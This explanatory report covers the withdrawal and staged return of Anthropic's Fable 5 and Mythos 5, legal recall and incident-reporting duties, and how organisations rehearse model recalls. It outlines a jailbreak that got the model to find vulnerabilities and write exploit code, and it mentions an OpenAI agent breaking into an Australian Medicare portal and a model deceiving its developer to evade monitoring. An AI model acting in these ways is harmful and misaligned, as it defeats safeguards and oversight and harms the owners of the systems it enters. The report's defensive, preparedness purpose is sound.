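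Cosmic, a software company whose customers run agents on its platform, switched every agent set to use Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so those customers did not have to do anything. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, none of the agents stopped working. However, the agents changed models before customers had tested the new one, and they stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless someone switched them back by hand.

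### The reasons for the order, and Anthropic's objection

The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic later learned that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The administration feared that hostile actors could use such methods, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

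The safeguards matter because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. It offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations for defensive work, and relied on the safeguards in Fable 5 to keep those abilities from everyone else.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker almost nothing new. All eight other models it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block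 unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that this jailbreak was not dangerous, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. It is weaker evidence about what the next jailbreak might unlock. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of harmful behaviour. A government could reasonably want to know how far a weakness extends before it lets a model with such abilities stay on the market.

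But the way the government acted is harder to defend. When the order took effect, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, so it could not easily fix the problem or challenge the claim. The two sides had probably already discussed a withdrawal, since Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

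Some observers suspected other motives. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over contract terms. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Kahn that it was unclear whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as dangerous.

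Neither side had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic says it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The June draft does not specify how to combine the scores or what total would justify a recall.

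### The return in stages

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic decides who can use it, so it does not depend on filters alone to keep attackers out. Fable 5, which is open to the public, came back with a better filter.

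Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user, and the request goes to Opus 4.8. CAISI tested both sets of safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
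| 12 June | The government issued its order, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services |

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry were to follow as quickly as possible, with no fixed date. On 30 June, Anthropic was still arranging access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, in the US and abroad. The next day, it added a note that access to both models had been restored.

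Anthropic describes a new classifier but no change to the model. If the weights stayed the same, the withdrawn and restored versions of Fable 5 would have the same weight hash. The service had still changed, and a coding agent that had worked well on 11 June might now have more of its requests sent to Opus 4.8. Customers therefore had reason to retest their agents before relying on the restored model.

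### What customers had to do

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies that had built either model into their own systems to look beyond employees who log in to Claude directly. It recommends checking internal tools, sales platforms, code-management systems and autonomous agents, along with every alias, routing rule and fallback setting that could lead to either model. It also recommends asking whether any vendor could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the company intervenes.

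The company has to search for both names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents them as separate products, and a team that searched only for Mythos, which had the reputation for danger, would have missed Fable, the version most companies used. An inventory should therefore record that two products share an underlying model whenever the developer discloses it.

Suppose the vendor behind the company's 26 agents is Anthropic. A search of their settings for "fable" finds only four of the seven agents that have used Fable 5. The gateway logs show two more, because a router had sent some of their requests to the model since 9 June. The seventh reached it through Copilot, so its calls never appeared in the logs.

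Greenberg Traurig also advises keeping records of when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. Logs can supply much of this if they record both the model an agent requested and the model that answered, as tokenmixai suggests. If a regulator later asks whether a foreign employee used Fable 5 after the order, the company will also need to know who was behind each request. The logs won't identify the employee if an internal tool forwards everyone's questions under a single account.

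Before switching to another model, a company should check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and any requirement to validate a new model. On Copilot, for example, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days, whereas GitHub lists no retention for the other Claude models there. Moving an agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 therefore raised no new retention problem, but moving it back could if the agent had since taken on work for a client who had been promised that nobody would keep its data.

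Companies also needed to block Fable 5 in their own systems, even after Anthropic had switched it off. Otherwise, any agent still set to use it could have resumed on 1 July without anyone deciding to allow it. tokenmixai recommends restoring the model only after the status page shows the incident as resolved and a test call from the company's own account succeeds. Willison's test supports the second check, because the status page and the API disagreed for more than an hour on the night of the shutdown.

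### The EU's power to request a recall

The US government used export controls, which legislators had not written with AI recalls in mind. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The EU's AI Act includes a power written for the purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

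Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply with a request. Article 93 sets no particular threshold for a recall. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition.

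The EU procedure is much slower than the US one. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Under Article 94, which applies the procedural rights from EU product rules, a provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent, so a provider that received notice on 12 June 2026 would have had until 26 June to reply.

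The AI Office prefers informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls a first tool of choice. The office may also lack the staff for more forceful action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

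### Whether "recall" and "withdrawal" fit a model

Article 3 of the Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use when deployers (the organisations that use it) already have it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. The Act treats a model as a component of a system, so neither definition strictly covers the models that Article 93 is about. Lawyers will presumably apply them by analogy.

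The analogy works well for a model behind an API. Shutting off the API is both a withdrawal and a recall, because new customers cannot get the model and existing ones cannot use it. Anthropic's shutdown in June would have met both definitions.

The analogy works badly for open weights. Taking down the download page would count as a withdrawal, but the developer cannot carry out a recall, and a user who sends a file back can keep a copy.

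Fine-tuned versions of a model can be harder to recall. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the result only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The company with forty agents would probably not count as the provider of its three fine-tuned models, so the Commission could not easily send it a recall request, and a request to the original developer might not reach those models. National authorities could still order the company to withdraw or recall an AI system built on such a model if they found under Article 79 that the system presented a risk.

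### Duties to report incidents

The EU, California and New York each require some developers to report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code of Practice |
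| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. How long signatories have to report an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

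California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
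- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows the Californian definitions but sets a shorter deadline. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

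The jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal would probably not have been reportable under any of these laws, which mostly concern harm that has already occurred. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak, and the US government recalled the model over harm that could occur.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

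At least two months therefore passed between the breach and the notice, far longer than any fixed deadline in the table. But OpenAI may not have broken any of these reporting laws. Because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, it could have been reportable in California only under the fourth category, which requires deception of the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to notify California's emergency office, not Australia. The EU rules and the RAISE Act also require reports to their own authorities, not to the organisation whose system the agent entered.

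The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident or determines that one has occurred. A developer that searches its logs slowly can take months to find a break-in and still report it on time. Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, from January, until August. Data-breach laws don't reliably lead to earlier notice, because they usually put the duty to notify on the organisation that held the data, which may not know about the break-in.

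Organisations can close part of this gap in their own recall plans. The review of what the suspect agents did should list every outside system they entered or changed. The organisation should contact each system's owner as soon as the access is confirmed, without waiting to learn why the model did it. OpenAI did this in July, when it informed Hugging Face on the day OpenAI's responders made the connection. A plan could adopt New York's 72 hours as its own limit for telling victims. It should also set a date for finishing the search, because the 72 hours start only at discovery and don't limit how long the search takes.

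### No duty to keep an inventory or hold a drill

None of these laws requires an organisation to keep an inventory of the agents that depend on a model, or to rehearse a recall. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but each developer decides whether its plan includes drills. In California, an incident report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The report does not have to identify the exact artifact, the models derived from it or the agents that ran on it.

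The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. The documentation helps those companies understand the model, but neither the provider nor the Commission learns from it which agents would stop if the model were withdrawn. The Commission could therefore request a recall without anyone knowing what depended on the model.

A company must comply with an order like the one in June whether or not it has prepared. Greenberg Traurig's first practical step is to identify every direct and indirect integration that could call a frontier model. Most companies that received that advice in June would have had to start this inventory from scratch while the order was already in force.

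## Rehearsing a recall

An organisation can rehearse a recall in a *tabletop exercise*, where a facilitator describes an incident as it develops and the people who would handle it say what they would do. It can also run a *live drill*, where it declares a harmless model artifact suspect and its teams must use their real records and controls to find and restrict the agents that run on it.

A tabletop exercise takes an afternoon and puts no systems at risk. It is good at exposing confusion about authority, such as when two managers each believe the other can order a shutdown. But participants describe how they believe their systems work. If the head of security says the registry will list every agent on the suspect model, the facilitator usually can't check, and the exercise goes on as if the list were complete.

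A live drill tests the list and shows whether a gateway block works, where the blocked calls go and how long each step takes. It cannot test the diagnosis, because a sound model produces no faults to replay and the organiser has to invent test results. It also cannot show how a model that looks for ways around its limits would react to the recall. A live drill can also do damage, for example if the team can't restore the access it removed. Most organisations should therefore start with a tabletop exercise and fix the gaps it exposes before they try a live drill.

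### Exercises on record

On 13 June 2024, CISA held what it called the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from 15 companies, including OpenAI, IBM and Palantir, and from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

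The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. Participants worked out what information they would share and how companies and government would coordinate. A CISA official told CyberScoop that the exercise was partly meant to establish a common vocabulary with companies new to this work.

The AI system appears to have been mainly a target. One participant, Palo Alto Networks, spoke of simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system". An attacker could compromise a system by tampering with its model, which would call for a recall, but neither CISA's announcement nor CyberScoop's report mentions anyone tracing or withdrawing a model.

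The published results are general. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, written by a participant, stresses information sharing, trust between companies and government, and the danger of attacks on open-source models. It does not report how long any decision took or which decisions went wrong.

CISA held a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it tested a draft playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents, which CISA later published. The consultancy RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) describes the CISA playbook as guidance on sharing information voluntarily and notes that it does not cover risks to life, health, property or the environment.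 A recall team needs to know whom to tell, and these exercises were much more relevant to that than to finding a model's descendants or stopping its agents.

CISA scheduled the tenth Cyber Storm, which it calls the country's most expansive cyber exercise, for autumn 2026. CISA's short description of the series covers cyber response in general and does not mention a suspect AI model.

Most companies have probably never rehearsed a model recall. Zentera's *How to Respond to a Compromised Open-Weight Model* says that almost none have, but Zentera sells recall software and cites no survey. Meghnagi and colleagues write that most organisations now have an inventory of their AI systems, but far fewer have worked out what to do if one is compromised. Neither source gives measured results from a drill in which the model was the suspect. Planners can get real timings from OpenAI's shutdown in July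 2026 and Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were in effect unplanned tests.

### What the Coalition for Secure AI recommends

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a tabletop exercise every quarter, with a different type of scenario each time and people from several departments. It also recommends separate technical drills in which staff practise log analysis, test containment and recovery, and measure their response times. Its third recommendation is full-team simulations that include business managers and practice notices to regulators. It sets no frequency for the drills or the simulations.

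The tabletop scenarios come from the framework's list of 20 incident types, most of which involve someone attacking or misusing an AI system. Only a few would make the model itself the suspect, such as a hidden backdoor, poisoned training data or "Rogue Agentic AI", defined as an agent taking unexpected actions. The framework's example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when a user says thanks. A company that wants to rehearse a recall will have to write a more demanding scenario.

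In the framework's sample division of roles, AI engineers take a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, the legal team advises, and the communications team is kept informed. A drill can show whether these people are reachable and whether waiting for legal advice delays the shutdown.

The Coalition for Secure AI lists the model's name and version among the essential log fields, but not a hash. An organiser could expose this gap by giving the drill's suspect artifact the same name and version as one that is not under suspicion.

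### Zentera's playbook and its 15-minute target

Zentera has published a seven-step recall procedure for open-weight models. It covers much the same ground as the steps in earlier sections, and adds one trigger that has nothing to do with a fault: a developer may withdraw or change the model's licence so that the company can no longer use it. Zentera suggests running the procedure as a tabletop first, with these questions:

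- Which artifacts are in service now, by hash?
- Which agents use each one?
- Who declares a recall, and on what evidence?
- Who can block the model across the whole organisation, and what confirmation do they need?
- How long does it take to get from the decision to the last agent narrowed?
- Which tests must a replacement pass, and who is responsible for them?
- How will the company prove that the old model is gone?

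These are good questions, but participants can answer the first two with a confident guess. The facilitator should ask them to run the query and show the result, which makes the tabletop a little more like a drill.

Under Zentera's division of authority, declaring a recall ends the affected agents' sessions without further confirmation. Security operations staff may then restrict or suspend agents, but only a named administrator may block the model everywhere. Evidence is saved later in the procedure, so a drill should check what ending the sessions destroys or leaves half finished.

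Zentera aims to narrow every affected agent within 15 minutes of the decision. It calls this target "an internal operational benchmark rather than an industry standard" and gives no evidence that any company has met it. According to RockCyber, OWASP's draft playbook for malicious agent skills allows an hour to respond to the most critical incidents.

Whether 15 minutes is fast enough depends on what the agents can do in that time. Suppose the company's fourteen agents make nearly all of their 10,000 daily calls during a twelve-hour working day, or about 200 calls every 15 minutes. If the fault appears once in a thousand calls, there is roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one wrong account number in that time. That risk may be acceptable for invoices that a clerk can still stop, but 15 minutes would be too slow for an agent that can delete a customer database in a single action.

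The target also counts time only from when someone decides to act. A company could spend a day arguing over the evidence, narrow every agent in 14 minutes and still report success, so it needs a separate target for the time between the first warning and the decision.

### How certificate authorities rehearse

Website security has a similar problem and a rule that requires rehearsals. Certificate authorities issue the digital certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. An authority that discovers it issued thousands of certificates improperly has to revoke them within 24 hours or five days, depending on the cause, according to DigiCert (2025), one of these authorities. Any site that has not installed a new certificate by then may stop working for visitors. As in a model recall, one fault affects many customers who did nothing wrong and would prefer to wait.

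In July 2025, the industry's standards body, the CA/Browser Forum, voted to require every authority to plan for such an event (*Ballot SC-089*, 2025). Of the 30 certificate issuers that voted, 29 supported the ballot and one abstained. All three voters on the browser side supported it. Since December 2025, authorities have had to state publicly that they have a plan, test it every year and learn from the results.

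The text of the rule, *Mass Revocation Plans*, lists what a plan must contain. Several items would suit a model recall with little change:

| Certificate authority's plan | Equivalent for a model recall |
|---|---|
| Specific, measurable thresholds that activate the plan | For example, an advisory that names an artifact used by five or more agents |
| Up-to-date contact details for customers | An owner and a deputy for every agent |
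| A list of automated and manual steps | Which agents the team can narrow by script, and which by hand |
| Targets for triage, revocation, replacement and review | Targets for declaring, narrowing, replacing and checking past outputs |
| A yearly test, and a schedule for acting on the results | The same |

A template in Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* suggests thresholds of 100 affected certificates or 1% of those in use. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and decides which certificate authorities the browser trusts.

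An authority can meet the testing requirement with a tabletop exercise, a simulation or a test environment, none of which involves revoking a certificate that a customer is using. Mozilla originally wanted something much closer to a live drill. *MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) proposed that each authority revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days every year.

Many authorities objected. Roman Fischer of SwissSign reported that the company's lawyers wanted to amend its customer contracts first, because customers might sue over a revocation made only as a test. Others asked why authorities that had always met their deadlines should have to disrupt their customers. Matt Palmer, who had monitored revocations, replied that procedures decay without use and that even good authorities have faults only a real test will find.

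For a recall team, the most useful part of the debate was about why past revocations had been late. Rob Stradling of Sectigo counted 30 reports of late revocation against 20 authorities in 2024 and remembered most of the delays as deliberate. Fischer agreed that the authorities could generally have revoked on time but had given weight to customers' warnings about the damage. Palmer thought that many cases had other causes. If Stradling and Fischer are right, a test of the technical steps would have missed the main problem, which was that authorities agreed to delays when important customers asked for them.

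Another participant, Mike Shaver, wanted outsiders to choose the certificates. He argued that otherwise an authority would be tempted to "roll the dice again" whenever the draw included a large or stubborn customer, and those are the customers most worth testing. The same temptation exists in a model recall drill, so someone outside the security and AI teams should choose which agents the drill affects.

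The random revocations are not in the final rule. Mozilla now states that it grants no exceptions to the deadlines and may stop trusting an authority that repeatedly misses them without good reason. Auditors can see the test records, but the authorities do not have to publish their plans.

A certificate authority records the certificates it issues, so it already has much of the list that a recall team has to build. An exercise modelled closely on the certificate rule would therefore test notices, deadlines and replacements well, but could leave out the search for copies, descendants and agents.

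### A two-hour drill

Suppose the company with forty agents has replaced its faulty base model with a sound one, P. It has fine-tuned P into three models, one each for letters, invoices and code, and these run the same fourteen agents as before. It also keeps a quantized copy of the invoice model as a spare. Because P is harmless, the company can declare it suspect and practise a recall on it.

An organiser from outside the security and AI teams prepares the drill. The organiser adds six test agents with dummy credentials and simulated tools:

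- two use a small model trained on the invoice model's answers, whose record names an unrelated parent;
- two sit behind a router that sends some of their requests to P;
- one belongs, according to the registry, to an employee who has left;
- one runs on a laptop with its own copy of P.

The team therefore has 20 agents to find. For the drill, an agent counts as narrowed when it has lost its write access and its calls go to a replacement that the company has already tested. The owners of the real agents know the date but not which model will be suspect. Clerks stand by to process urgent invoices, one person can end the drill at any time, and the team has tested the script that will restore everyone's access.

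At 9:00, the team receives a notice that P sometimes alters dates. The notice gives P's hash and test results, invented for the exercise, with errors in 4 of 1,000 replays. The team has to decide whether to declare a recall and whether to restrict any agents first. Five developments follow.

| Time | Development | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The owner of one agent left in the spring, and the registry lists no deputy | Who may narrow an agent when nobody can say what it does? |
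| 9:40 | The replacement has reached its usage limit, and the gateway is sending invoices to the quantized spare | Should the team turn off the fallback and let requests fail? |
| 9:45 | A data scientist remembers training a small model on the invoice model's answers | Is one person's memory enough to narrow the agents that use it? |
| 10:00 | The head of finance refuses to let the invoice agents lose payment access, because suppliers expect their money by noon | Who can overrule finance, and would any exception be safe? |
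| 10:20 | A subsidiary that received a copy of the letters model does not answer its emergency number | Who keeps trying, and can the company cut off the subsidiary's access to its systems meanwhile? |

The fallback happens automatically if the team has left the spare on the gateway's list, and the organiser mentions it only if nobody has noticed. The head of finance plays a part agreed with the organiser but should argue as hard as in a real incident. The team has to reach the person with the authority and get a decision, not just say "We would escalate it". One reasonable outcome is that finance pays the urgent suppliers by hand, with a clerk copying each account number from the original invoice.

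The call to the subsidiary is practice for a handoff. RockCyber points out that when a model runs on someone else's platform, containing it partly means asking a party the company does not control to act. For the same reason, the company could invite the vendor behind its other 26 agents to the next drill.

### Measuring the result

Five measures cover most of what the company needs to know. The results below are invented.

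| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | From the first warning to the declaration | 24 minutes |
| Share of true dependents found | Agents found without a hint, divided by all agents that use an affected model | 17 of 20, or 85% |
| Time until the last agent is narrowed | From the declaration until every true dependent has been narrowed | Unfinished after 96 minutes |
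| Agents stopped needlessly | Narrowed agents that do not use an affected model | 2 of 21 |
| Calls still reaching the old model | Calls that P or any of its descendants answers after the declaration | 569 |

In this example, the team declares a recall at 9:24 and the drill ends at 11:00. The team never finds the agent on the laptop, so the third measure has no final value. Reporting 67 minutes, the point at which the team narrowed the last agent it knew about, would reward the team for missing the laptop agent.

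The 85% also makes the team's search look better than it was. The team found all fourteen real agents, which were in the registry, but only three of the six that the organiser had added. The company should report the two groups separately. The organiser's list may also be incomplete, since unregistered real agents could be using P. The company can estimate how many there are by comparing its registry with its gateway logs.

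To count the remaining calls, suppose that each of the 20 agents makes one call a minute to an affected model until the team narrows it:

| Agents | Minutes after the declaration | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 6 letters, 5 code and 2 behind the router | 12 | 156 |
| 1 without an owner | 34 | 34 |
| 2 on the small model | 41 | 82 |
| 3 invoice agents | 67 | 201 |
| 1 on the laptop | 96, never narrowed | 96 |
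| Total | | 569 |

Thirteen of the 20 agents met Zentera's 15-minute target. If all 20 had taken exactly 15 minutes, the total would have been 300 calls. The invoice agents, which kept running on the spare while finance argued, made the largest share of the actual 569 calls. The count has to include every affected artifact, because a dashboard that counted only calls to the invoice model would have shown none after 9:36, when the team blocked it.

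The agents had also made 480 calls in the 24 minutes before the declaration, nearly half of all calls after the first warning. Zentera's target doesn't cover these calls. In this case, the company would gain most by letting the person on duty remove write access before anyone declares a recall, and by agreeing with finance in advance how to pay urgent suppliers.

The team needlessly stopped two agents, which ran on the vendor's model and had names similar to those of the code agents. This did little harm if their owners lost only an hour of work. The company should still record the number of agents stopped needlessly, because a team could find every true dependent by stopping all forty agents.

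A single drill is better at finding particular gaps than at measuring how good the team is. The team found three of six hidden agents, so its true success rate on such agents could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. But each miss points to something the company can fix. It needs to record which teacher model the small model was trained from, and to include laptops in the search. The organiser should hide the next set of agents in different places, or a better score may only mean that the team remembers where to look.
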